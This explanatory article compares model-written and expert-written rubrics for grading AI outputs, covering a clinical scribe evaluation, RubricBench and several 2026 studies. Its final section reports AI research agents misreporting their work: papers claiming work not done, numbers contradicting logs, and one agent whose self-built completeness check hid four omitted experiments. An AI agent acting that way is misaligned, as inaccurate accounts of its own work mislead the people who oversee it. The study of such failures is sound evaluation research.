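A more direct check would be to have other computer scientists choose between each original section and its replacement without knowing which is which. If they picked the replacements as often as the model graders did, there would be no bias to correct.

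## Clinicians and a model write rubrics for the same 823 cases

Canvas Medical, a US company that makes medical records software, had experts and a model write rubrics for the same cases, so the two can be compared directly. The rubrics are for grading Hyperscribe, the company's AI scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinician's notes.

In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits by 168 patients and 87 were synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics, two per case, without seeing each other's work. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a third rubric for each case. The typical rubric had five weighted criteria for what the note of that visit should contain, and a model did all the scoring.

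### The best-worst test

Before writing a rubric, a clinician read the transcript, the patient's history and three to five notes by different versions of Hyperscribe, then picked the best note and the worst. The model grader scored both notes three times against the clinician's rubric. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score. Two invented rubrics show how strict this is:

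| | Best note's scores | Worst note's scores | Lowest best against highest worst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric A | 92, 88, 90 | 70, 75, 86 | 88 > 86 | Accepted |
| Rubric B | 92, 88, 90 | 70, 75, 89 | 88 < 89 | Rejected |

Rubric B fails even though the best note leads by 12 points on average. The rule therefore removes rubrics that the grader scores inconsistently, as well as those that put the notes in the wrong order. Clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and 3,060 of them (53%) passed. The passing rubrics separated the two notes by a median of 82.9 points, and the grader usually gave a note the same score all three times.

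Passing this test is weaker evidence than its strictness suggests. It shows that a rubric reproduces its author's preference between two notes the author had already read, but not that the rubric would rank a third note correctly. Clinicians could also try again, and they wrote about 3.5 rubrics for each one the team used. If a rubric unrelated to quality had a 40% chance of passing, at least one of three attempts would pass 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The clinicians were not writing at random, and lucky passes would rarely produce a gap of 83 points. But one clinician said that some cases felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring rule. A trivial criterion added for that reason would affect the score of every later note.

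*FinProBench (2026)*, a benchmark for AI agents on financial work, also tests whether its rubrics separate work known to differ in quality, but only as a consistency check. Its main comparison between people and models uses a broader rubric prepared without the expert's work, which avoids building the expert's advantage into the criteria.

The team did not run the best-worst test on the model's rubrics, although the clinicians had already picked the notes needed for it. At the rate implied by the team's cost table, about 6 cents to score one note against one rubric, testing all 823 against both clinicians' picks would have cost about $600. *Auto-Rubric as Reward (2026)* ran a similar check on model-written rubrics for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. 87% of those rubrics identified the preferred output at the first attempt, and the researchers discarded fewer than 4%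 after revision. In the Canvas comparison, therefore, only the clinicians' rubrics had been filtered by such a test.

### Agreement across seven versions

The team used the rubrics to compare seven versions of Hyperscribe. Each version wrote ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. The team ranked each set of ten notes by their scores under each rubric, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed. The clinicians did not rank the notes themselves, so "agreement between clinicians" here means agreement between rankings from two clinicians' rubrics, both applied by the same model.

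| Version | Median score (%) | Tau, two clinicians | Tau, clinician and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Detection by note section | 83.3 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer models | 94.7 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Cheaper models for simple steps | 94.8 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

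In the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other clearly more than with the model's. In the last three, the model's rubric agreed with a clinician's at least as well as another clinician's did. Ten notes form 45 pairs, so without ties, a tau of 0.55 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 35 pairs, and a tau of 0.42 means about 32. Random rankings would agree on 22 or 23.

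The notes probably did improve. The engineers are unlikely to have simply tuned Hyperscribe to the rubrics, because the median score barely moved while they changed prompts, then rose by 11 points when they switched to newer models. Users' comments also suggest improvement, with error reports falling from 79% of comments in September 2025 to 30% in December, although Shah and colleagues had only 107 comments for the whole period.

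### Ceiling compression

Better notes can make experts appear to agree less. Suppose two clinicians' rubrics score four notes from an early version and four from a later one. In this invented example, the rubrics differ by exactly the same amounts both times:

| | Early: clinician A | Early: clinician B | Later: clinician A | Later: clinician B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 50 | 53 | 93 | 96 |
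| Note 2 | 66 | 62 | 96 | 92 |
| Note 3 | 81 | 84 | 94 | 97 |
| Note 4 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 94 |

The early notes' scores are far enough apart that differences of 3 or 4 points don't change their order, so tau is 1. The later notes all score around 95, so the same differences reverse four of the six pairs and tau falls to (2 − 4) ÷ 6, or −0.33, although the clinicians' standards have not changed. The team calls this ceiling compression. The same effect lowered the intraclass correlation on some of Lin's exam questions.

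Compression also affects training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric (2026)* finds that a fixed rubric gradually stops separating a model's answers as the model improves.

Scores can hit a ceiling because of the rubric or because of the notes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us? (2026)* suggests redesigning the rubric to find out which. If sharper criteria spread the scores out again, the old rubric was too vague. If they don't, the outputs may be alike. In the paper's role-play test, a redesign widened the gap between two models from 26% to 30% of the scale. The Canvas team kept its original rubrics, so some of the later notes may differ in ways that no criterion measures.

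### Whether the model's rubrics improved

The team argues that ceiling compression cannot be the whole explanation. If it were, agreement between clinicians and the model should have fallen along with agreement between clinicians, but agreement with the model held steady or rose. The team attributes the difference to improvement in the model's rubrics.

If the model rubrics stayed the same, however, they cannot explain a better match. Shah and colleagues list writing the 823 model rubrics as a one-time cost, and the figures include only one rubric per case. The notes did change between versions, so any better match must come from the notes or from how the team measured agreement.

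The first half of the argument is stronger. Compression may affect some rubrics more than others, and the clinicians' rubrics might have reached their ceiling sooner than the model's. A rough calculation can test whether this would be enough. Let c be how accurately a clinician's rubric orders the notes, and m how accurately the model's does. If both measure the same underlying quality, agreement between clinicians is roughly proportional to c × c, and agreement between a clinician and the model is roughly proportional to c × m.

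Between the first four versions and the last three, average agreement between clinicians fell from 0.53 to 0.41, so c fell by about 12%. If m had stayed the same, agreement with the model should have fallen from 0.38 to 0.34. It rose to 0.44, which would require m to be about 30% higher, so uneven compression alone doesn't explain the rise.

The later notes may have differed from one another mostly in ways that the model's rubrics happened to cover. Early notes might have differed in whether they recorded the main diagnosis, and later ones in how many details they included. A model-written list of details could rank the later notes well even if it was no better than earlier lists.

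Tied scores are another possible cause. In versions 5 and 6, at least a quarter of notes scored 100%, so many notes must have tied. Variants of tau treat ties differently. Several are undefined when every item in a ranking has the same score, and analysts usually drop those cases. In *Ties Matter*, a study of automatic scores for translations, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) rounded one metric's scores into a few broad bands. Its tau rose substantially, partly because difficult cases dropped out.

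If the clinicians' rubrics and the model's produced ties in different cases, the two tau columns could cover different sets of notes. The model's advantage was at most 0.07 and disappeared in version 7, so a small effect of this kind could explain it. Recalculating both columns on the same cases, with the same treatment of ties, would show whether the reversal is real. The team could also look for early cases where all ten notes scored highly. If the model's rubrics matched the clinicians' there too, the type of case would be a better explanation than any improvement.

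The team suggests that model-written rubrics are most reliable as stand-ins for experts when scores are compressed. But this is also when experts' rubrics agree least, so matching them is easier. However, *From Feedback to Checklists* (Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues, 2025) found that a checklist based on clinicians' comments tracked expert preferences between notes, while a model's own checklist did not.

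### A thousandfold difference in cost

The clinicians spent 919 hours on the project, including training, reading the cases, picking notes and writing rubrics that failed. That is 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. The model wrote all 823 of its rubrics for about $14, or 2 cents each. The team reports a thousandfold difference in cost, but it is closer to 1,500-fold. The team also left out nearly half of the clinicians' accepted rubrics, so each one it used cost about $56, which makes the difference larger still.

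The comparison leaves out the cost of checking the model's rubrics. To run the best-worst test on a new case, a clinician would still have to read the transcript and the notes, then choose between the notes, which probably accounts for a large part of those 17.7 minutes. The team also saves this money only once per case, because it can reuse either kind of rubric for every new version. At the same hourly rate, the clinicians' time was worth about $92,000. Generating and scoring about 57,000 notes cost another $25,000, or about $3,600 per version.

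The team recommends using model-written rubrics for broad routine testing and clinicians' rubrics as the standard to check them against. That is sensible, but the clinicians' rubrics need updating, because rubrics that give most new notes nearly full marks are a poor standard.

### What a score of 95% covers

The rubrics measure whether a note faithfully records the visit. If a clinician prescribes the wrong dose and Hyperscribe records that dose accurately, the note deserves full marks. A high score therefore doesn't show that the AI can make medical decisions. Even for documentation, the clinicians found it hard to write criteria for treatment plans, and one said that the resulting rubrics "tended to be very generic".

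The median also doesn't show how bad the worst notes were. In version 5, half the notes scored about 95% or more, but the standard deviation was still 28 points. A spread that wide requires some very low scores, and one note in ten scoring close to zero would be enough to produce it.

Every rubric had to include two broad criteria, one of them on completeness, so they make up two of the five criteria in a typical rubric. Because all three rubrics for a case share them, they probably raise every tau in the comparison. They are also the kind of criterion that model graders apply badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight grader designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error. The graders scored the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time when it contained something added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a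 fact was missing, compared with 50% for guessing.

Detection improved when the grader first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Case-specific criteria such as "Records the penicillin allergy" already give the grader some of these facts to look for.

Broad questions can also cause false alarms. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, a paper from the scribe company Suki AI, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) asked graders one general question about text in the wrong section of a note. The graders found every planted error but also flagged 70% of the unaltered notes. Some of those flags may have been correct, since the unaltered notes also had faults. Still, narrower questions about one pair of sections at a time were much better at separating notes with planted errors from unaltered ones.

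Audits of other scribes are less reassuring than the 95% median. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes by three commercial products. In a sample of these notes, the figure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strict the reviewers' standard was. *UW Medicine's AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians (2026)* reports that AI notes were consistently worse than clinicians' own, especially in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. These figures aren't directly comparable with Canvas's, because a five-criterion rubric has limited coverage.

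Canvas also has an interest in the result. Four of the nine people who wrote Shah and colleagues' paper are Canvas employees or contractors, and the other five were clinician evaluators on the project. Canvas paid for the clinicians' work. The team is releasing the cases and rubrics through PhysioNet, a medical data repository, so outside researchers could run the best-worst test on the model's rubrics and recalculate the agreement figures.

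## How model-written rubrics differ from expert ones

Canvas's figures show how closely two rubrics rank the same notes, but not which criteria a model leaves out. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the criteria directly. Its dataset has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human-written rubric and a human verdict on which answer is better.

The answer pairs come from existing human preference datasets. The team kept a pair if the instruction was complex, if the worse answer looked better, or if model graders reasoned badly about it. An answer counted as looking better if it was at least 1.5 times as long, had neater formatting or sounded more confident. For each instruction, two annotators separately wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only the criteria the annotators agreed on.

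### Three ways to grade the same pair

A model grader then picked the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had first written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Grader (accuracy, %) | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
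| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The seven graders in the study did about 26 points better on average with human rubrics than with their own. The grader and the procedure stayed the same, so the difference comes from the rubric. The gap was largest on safety questions, where graders were right 25–39% of the time with model-written rubrics and at least 88% of the time with human ones. The human rubrics included criteria for when the answer should be a refusal, and the models' rubrics usually didn't.

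The 26-point gap partly reflects how the team chose the pairs. They included some pairs because model graders had reasoned badly about them, but none because human rubrics had failed on them. The gap was therefore measured on hard, misleading cases and would probably shrink on a random sample.

Human rubrics also left about 15% of the verdicts wrong, partly because graders misapplied them. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The grader noted that one answer lacked it, then chose that answer anyway for its better explanation.

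### Missed and invented criteria

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference between the rubrics in two ways:

recall = human criteria matched by at least one model criterion ÷ all human criteria

invented share = model criteria that match no human criterion ÷ all model criteria

For the five rubric-writing methods in the study, recall (the share of human criteria that the model's rubric matched) ranged from 26% to 54%. The invented share (the share of the model's criteria that matched no human criterion) ranged from 54% to 76%. For example, if the human rubric has 5 criteria and the model writes 15, of which 3 match a total of 2 human criteria, recall is 2 ÷ 5 = 40% and the invented share is 12 ÷ 15 = 80%.

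The paper calls the second measure the "hallucination rate", which is too harsh because an unmatched criterion may be sensible. Long rubrics will always have many unmatched criteria. Most human rubrics had only 4 to 6 criteria, so a 15-item rubric that covered each of 5 human criteria once would have a hallucination rate of 67%. Low recall is better evidence of a problem, because a longer rubric should make it easier to cover what people care about.

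One user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required an answer to identify the missing rate, ask for it and avoid calculating from a guess. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate.

The omission is serious because a confident figure based on an arbitrary rate could mislead someone planning for retirement. But the human rubric is debatable too, since a good financial adviser might ask for the rate and also show what 3% would yield, which would fail one of the human criteria.

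### More attempts, same omissions

Asking models for more rubrics did not improve their accuracy, which suggests that they don't miss criteria merely by chance. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 32 rubrics per question instead of 4, its accuracy went from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash stayed around 57% however many it wrote, and two rounds of revising its rubric raised its accuracy only from 58.0% to 58.2%. With two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4%, and with eight it reached 85.3%.

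The likely reason is that the omissions are systematic. A model that treats the savings question as a calculation will probably do so on the thirtieth attempt as well. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that model-written rubrics are consistent when the same model writes them but differ considerably between models. Combining rubrics from several models might therefore recover more of the missing criteria than sampling one model repeatedly, although different models can also omit the same criteria.

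### From general questions to company purchases

RubricBench offers little direct evidence about specialist fields. General chat makes up 36.5% of its pairs, coding 23.9%, science and mathematics 23.8%, instruction following 8.8% and safety 7.0%. Any similar gap in medicine, law or finance has to be inferred. It could be larger there because a model may not know what practitioners worry about, or smaller because many professions have published guidelines that a model can use.

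Some direct evidence comes from due diligence, the checks that lawyers and accountants make before one company buys another. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write criteria for tasks with 5 to 17 source documents each. Senior professionals had written 58 to 73 criteria per task. The system searched the documents in several ways, such as going through contract provisions one at a time or following a company's name across documents.

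On four test tasks, the resulting pool of criteria covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. Each new kind of search raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria with the same kind of search raised it by at most 1.5. RubricBench also found that repetition is a poor way to uncover missing criteria.

The system then had to choose 60 criteria from the pool without seeing the experts' rubric, and coverage fell to 34.9%. Selecting with the experts' rubric kept the full 87.6% within the same limit. The paper calls this 52.7-point difference the coverage-selection gap. By this account, the model could name most of what the experts wanted, but the system could not identify which of its many suggestions mattered.

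The second half of that conclusion is less certain. The system ranked each criterion by how closely it resembled its neighbours in the pool, so the top 60 may have repeated a few popular points. A capable model that read the candidates and chose among them might do much better. The 87.6% is also uncertain, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched the experts', with no human check. The developers had also studied expert rubrics from 16 similar tasks, so the system had some expert help.

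### Showing the model physicians' rubrics

Expert rubrics for other questions can also serve as examples for the model. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on HealthBench with Qwen3-14B, a small model. For each new question, a search program found the 20 most similar questions with physician-written rubrics, and the model received those rubrics before writing its own.

| | No examples | Rubrics from similar questions |
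|---|---|---|
| Physicians' criteria missed | 56% | 41% |
| Invented criteria | 56% | 42% |
| Pairs of criteria that overlap | 13% | 17% |
| Correlation with scores from physicians' rubrics | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Retrieval reduced both omissions and inventions but made the rubrics more repetitive. One rubric awarded points for recommending transfer to a hospital and deducted points for failing to recommend it. HealthBench's physicians sometimes double-count in the same way, so the model may have learned this from them.

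That rubric was for answers to a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, who asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians wrote specific criteria. For example, an answer should tell her that if the umbilical cord came out first, she should raise her hips and not push the cord back in. An answer lost points for recommending manoeuvres that a person in labour cannot perform on herself. Without examples, the model wrote general criteria such as "Provides clear, actionable steps for contacting emergency services or arranging transport".

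The model's rubric also had a more basic fault. It gave −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so an answer would lose points for being careful. All five of its negative criteria had this mistake. Its positive criteria were worth 17 points and its negative ones −17, so an answer that did everything right would score:

(17 − 17) ÷ 17 = 0

Such errors may be common in rubrics written without examples, since these rubrics gave physicians' answers an average score of −0.04, while the physicians' rubrics gave them 0.37. The rubric written with retrieved examples for the same question had only one criterion with the wrong sign.

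Some of the benefit of examples comes from learning the format. Examples from random questions also show the format, and they raised the average score to 0.40 but the correlation only from 0.43 to 0.47. Examples from similar questions raised the correlation to 0.55, so relevant content seems to matter more than format for ranking answers.

Training the model on physicians' rubrics was less useful. It made the model's wording more like the physicians', but the model's criteria matched theirs in meaning slightly less well than the criteria it wrote with no examples or training.

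Model-written rubrics have also come close to expert ones in research. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics for grading AI agents' attempts to reproduce published experiments. The reference rubrics came from PaperBench, a benchmark whose criteria the original papers' authors helped to write. In the best of four set-ups, scores from the models' rubrics tracked those from the reference rubrics almost as well as a human baseline did, although the criteria themselves became only modestly more similar. The models' rubrics were often too fine-grained, too lenient and poorly suited to the paper's field.

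### Editing an answer to suit one rubric

When criteria are matched by meaning, the results depend on how a match is defined. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared the same rubrics under different definitions. The F1 between model and expert criteria was about 0.5 under a loose definition and as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to imply the other. RubricBench's recall figures probably depend on its definition of a match as well.

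They instead changed how well an answer met one rubric and measured the effect on its score under the other. GPT-5.6 Terra answered 105 HealthBench questions from outside the Hard subset. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a rubric for every question. Terra then edited its answer, changing as little as possible, until it either passed or failed every criterion in one rubric. Gemini 3.8 Flash rescored the edited answer with the other rubric. The team ignored weights and reworded negative criteria so that meeting a criterion was always good.

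The measure, called interventional transfer, is the net change as a share of the criteria that could have changed:

transfer of a passing edit = (passed after − passed before) ÷ failed before

transfer of a failing edit = (passed before − passed after) ÷ passed before

Suppose an answer passes 6 of the physicians' 10 criteria and fails 4. Terra edits it to pass the model's whole rubric, and the edited answer passes 7 of the physicians' criteria, so the transfer is (7 − 6) ÷ 4 = 25%. If Terra instead edits the original answer to fail the model's rubric, and the edited answer passes only 2 of the physicians' criteria, the transfer is (6 − 2) ÷ 6 = 67%. If an edit makes the answer pass one of the physicians' criteria it had failed but fail one it had passed, the transfer is 0.

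| Edit | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail the model's rubric | Loses 55–70% of the physicians' criteria it had passed |
| Fail the physicians' rubric | Loses 40–65% of the model's criteria it had passed |
| Pass the model's rubric | Gains 11% of the physicians' criteria it had failed (Opus 5); no significant gain for the other two |
| Pass the physicians' rubric | Significant gain on Qwen's rubrics only |

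At 11%, an answer that failed nine of the physicians' criteria would typically meet only one of them after satisfying Opus 5's whole rubric. Older measures did not reveal this problem. On four of them, all three models' rubrics scored between 0.3 and 0.75 out of 1, which looks mediocre but usable.

### Detecting decline and guiding improvement

A strong model's first answer already meets the criteria that almost any sensible rubric would include. If a baby has a high fever, for example, a physician's rubric and a model's would probably both require advice to see a doctor urgently, and the answer would already include it. The criteria the answer still fails are more specific to each rubric. The physician's may require asking about vaccinations, and the model's may require explaining how to take a temperature. Removing the urgent advice would lower both scores, but explaining how to take a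 temperature would raise only the score on the model's rubric.

The data support this explanation. On a 0–9 similarity scale, the model criteria that an answer already passed scored about 4.5 against the closest physician criterion, and those it failed scored about 3.5. Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers to change the result on one model criterion at a time. When they edited an answer to pass a criterion it had failed, it passed no additional physician criteria in 82–87% of cases. When they edited an answer to fail a criterion it had passed, it failed no additional physician criteria in only 47–57% of cases.

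Length may exaggerate the contrast. To make answers fail the model's rubric, Terra cut them to 42% of their original length on average, compared with 62% for the physicians' rubric. Removing over half of an answer will lower its score on almost any rubric. The edits for single criteria showed the same pattern while shortening answers by only 8%, so length isn't the whole explanation, though breaking a criterion still changed about twice as many words as fixing one. Cutting answers at random to the same length would show how much of the effect comes from lost text.

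The pattern also depends on the answers. It appeared with most of the other models whose answers the team tested, but not with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20. A model's rubric could still be a good guide to improving a weak answer if that answer lacks things both rubrics ask for.

Developers with a strong model can more safely use model-written rubrics to detect declines in answer quality than to confirm improvements. A sharp fall in the score after a software update is a good reason to investigate, but a rise is much weaker evidence that a physician would find the answers better.

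### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Support Vector Rubrics* that models write weak rubrics because developers ask them the wrong question. When asked what makes a good answer, a model lists qualities such as clarity and completeness, which two decent answers may share. The team instead showed a model pairs of answers with people's preferences and asked which criteria separated the better answer from the worse one.

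This produced a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For each new question, a small program selects six of them before seeing any answers. A grader compares answers A and B on each criterion, and the system adds up the results:

preference for A = a₁w₁z₁ + a₂w₂z₂ + … + a₆w₆z₆

Here zᵢ is positive if A does better on criterion i and negative if B does, wᵢ is the criterion's learned importance, and aᵢ is its relevance to the question. Training ran for three rounds. After each of the first two, the team looked for pairs that the system had ranked wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. They then had a model write plausible but worse answers to those questions and added criteria to tell the answers apart. The method is named after support vectors, the borderline cases that determine the boundary in a classic type of classifier.

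On RubricBench, the grader gpt-oss-120b was right 59.0% of the time with its own rubrics, 83.1% with human rubrics and 82.8% with the learned ones. The learned rubrics reduced the gap with human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3. The main exception was safety, where the grader was right 83.8% of the time with learned rubrics and 92.5% with human ones, and only 33 criteria in the bank concerned safety.

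This is strong evidence that models can also write good criteria, but the system still depends on human judgment. It learned from about 36,600 pairs of answers that people had compared. In medicine or law, experts would have to make those comparisons. Some of RubricBench's pairs also come from HelpSteer3, the training dataset. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the system could still have learned the general preferences of HelpSteer3's annotators.

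The weights seem to matter more than the wording. With equal weights on all six selected criteria, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only about 5 points higher than with the grader's own rubrics. With just the top criterion, it was still 81.5%. The program selected science and mathematics criteria only twice across the benchmark, yet accuracy on science and mathematics questions was 82.4%. Much of the gain may therefore come from broad preferences, such as doing what the user asked and no more. These preferences help with misleading pairs but would not help the grader catch a wrong drug dose.

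On three broader benchmarks of human preferences, the learned rubrics barely changed the grader's average, which was 87.0% without a rubric and 87.2% with the learned ones. Its average fell to 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself, so a model-written rubric can be worse than having no rubric.

### Flaws in the expert standard

The learned and human rubrics reached nearly the same accuracy on RubricBench, but they got different pairs right. The learned rubrics alone were right on 152 pairs, and the human rubrics alone on 155. In one pair, the user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded completeness, so it favoured a longer reply with topics the user hadn't asked for. The learned rubrics favoured the short reply, as the original annotators had. But when a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the learned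 rubrics wrongly favoured a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text.

HealthBench's physician-written rubrics also did poorly at distinguishing physicians' answers from deliberately poor ones. Skalnes and colleagues tested this using a method from Dhole and Agichtein, and the physician's answer scored higher only about 60% of the time.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because the poor answers weren't very poor. A model had written them while trying to satisfy the rubric for an unrelated question. When eight models did this, their answers lost only 9–37% of the physicians' criteria that their ordinary answers met. Physicians' answers also tend to leave out much of what HealthBench rewards, so the test mainly shows that they are poor stand-ins for high-scoring answers.

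Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models label faults in the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional and counted a fault when most of the models agreed. By that standard, 56% of the criteria were too rigid or measured the wrong thing, and 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied.

These rates are weak evidence that the physicians wrote faulty criteria. The five models agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the type of fault. When a model flags a criterion as too rigid, the criterion may be faulty, or the model may have missed why it matters to the physician, which would be the same failure that RubricBench found.

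Dixit and Hosseini experimentally tested one fault, which is that some criteria bundle several requirements. The wording of these criteria determines how they award points. If a criterion gives 6 points for mentioning "at least one" of three warning signs, an answer that mentions one earns all 6. If that criterion is split into three worth 2 points each, the same answer earns 2. If the original criterion instead requires "all of" the signs, an answer that mentions two earns nothing before the split and 4 points after it.

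Splitting every bundled criterion lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and grader, and left their ranking unchanged. The drop could affect whether a model reaches a pass mark, but it hardly matters for choosing between models. The original wording may also be right. For example, if any of three painkillers would suit a patient, an answer that names one deserves full marks.

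Comparing a model's rubric with a single expert's treats every difference as the model's error, even when another expert would also have differed. Canvas avoided this by having two clinicians write rubrics for each case. The transfer test had only one physician-written rubric per question, so there is no physician result to compare with Opus 5's 11% gain. Opus 5 would be doing nearly as well as a physician if editing an answer to pass one physician's rubric gained only 15% on a second physician's, but it would be far behind if the gain were 60%.

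## Model drafts corrected by experts in science, finance and medicine

Expert rubrics are slow and expensive to write, while a model's rubrics cost almost nothing but can leave out much of what people care about. One compromise is to have a model write a draft and an expert correct it. The quality of the edited rubric depends largely on whether the expert notices what the draft left out.

### Fifteen research problems without an answer key

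Open research problems are hard to grade with rubrics because nobody knows the result in advance. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and to state what a successful follow-up must show. The 15 projects range from quantum computing to colour perception.

Each scientist described the idea in two or three sentences and listed any constraints. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a task specification and two rubrics. One rubric covered the research, including the files an AI agent must submit and the scientist's conditions for success. The other covered integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the experiment logs. The scientists then edited the drafts line by line. The agents could read every condition in the specification, so no agent failed because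 of a hidden requirement.

Nine agents each wrote a paper for every project, with code and logs, and had no time limit. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings. None of the 135 submissions met every condition. The integrity check failed 114 of them, most often because the paper did not match its code (90 submissions), its numbers contradicted the evidence (85) or it reported work that the agent had not done (68).

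Some of these faults are hard to see from the paper alone. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from that program's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished.

No paper passed, partly because each had to meet every criterion. A paper with a 95% chance of meeting each of 40 independent criteria would have only a 13% chance of meeting them all. When Lee and colleagues lowered the requirement to 90% of the criteria, 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers met the scientists' conditions for success.

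The rule also magnifies grading errors. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random would reject about a third of flawless papers graded on 40 criteria. Results also depend on the grader. In a sample of 52 submissions, Claude Opus 5.5's four gradings of one paper disagreed on whether it met every condition, so at least one must have passed it, whereas Astra never passed it. Astra also graded its own papers, which came first on the integrity check. Self-preference could explain part of that lead, but not why no paper passed.

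### What the scientists changed

The scientists made 112 edits, 71 to the task specifications and 41 to the rubrics. The rubric edits fall into four rough groups:

| Effect on the rubric | Edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a requirement or makes one stricter | 16 | A theory of colour perception must beat the best of five alternatives instead of a single one |
| Relaxes or removes a requirement | 9 | Ambitious extensions of a project become optional |
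| Corrects the science | 8 | The agent must count the type of quantum gate that the project's software actually produces |
| Clarifies the wording | 8 | In a laser project, "seeds" means random-number seeds, not seed lasers |

The counts are approximate because some edits would fit two groups. Additions are still the largest group, which is consistent with the finding that model-written rubrics tend to omit things. Drafts can also be too strict. Nine edits relaxed requirements that would have failed good papers under the all-or-nothing rule.

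One project, on simulating plasma with a quantum chip, accounts for 31 of the 112 edits, and 14 of those fix a single mistake. In the draft, agents had to choose a plasma phenomenon and then build a model of it. The scientist reversed the order, because it is not yet clear which phenomenon each version of the model can describe. Agents now have to choose a model first and then find out what it describes. The draft's order sounds sensible, so a non-expert would have had no reason to question it.

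At the other extreme, one project received a single edit, and the scientists left three of the 15 rubrics unchanged. Those drafts may have been good, or the scientists may have read them quickly, and the number of edits doesn't show which.

### Coverage of the scientists' later criticisms

RubricBench estimated rubric coverage by comparing a model's criteria with a human's, but the human may also have missed something. Lee and colleagues instead showed scientists three follow-ups to their own papers by different agents, without saying which agent had written which, and asked what was wrong with them. The researchers split the replies into 247 criticisms, then checked whether any criterion addressed each criticism and, if so, whether the grader's verdict agreed with the scientist's.

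| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Addressed by a criterion | Grader agreed, where addressed | Addressed and agreed, out of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is it close to your own paper in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |
| All three | 247 | 89% | 81% | 73% |

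Coverage was nearly complete for the goal and the major weaknesses, but lower for scientific quality, at 75%. These figures pool all criticisms. If each paper counts equally, coverage for scientific quality rises to 89%, because the gaps were concentrated in papers that received many criticisms.

The last column shows that if the grader's reading replaced the scientist's, about half of the criticisms about quality would be missed. Across all three questions, the rubrics did not address 26 criticisms, and the grader disagreed with the scientist on 41 that the rubrics did address. Adding criteria would therefore fix less than half of the problem.

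The criticisms that the rubrics missed or the grader misjudged were mostly subjective. One scientist complained that "The paper do not tell a story" and did not guide the reader through the findings, which no criterion covered. Another, reading a follow-up on how atoms interact in metals, objected that the paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method. Two criteria addressed this concern, but the grader gave the paper good marks on both because it included detailed comparisons with earlier methods. The scientist acknowledged the comparisons, but they did not explain why the method took the form it did.

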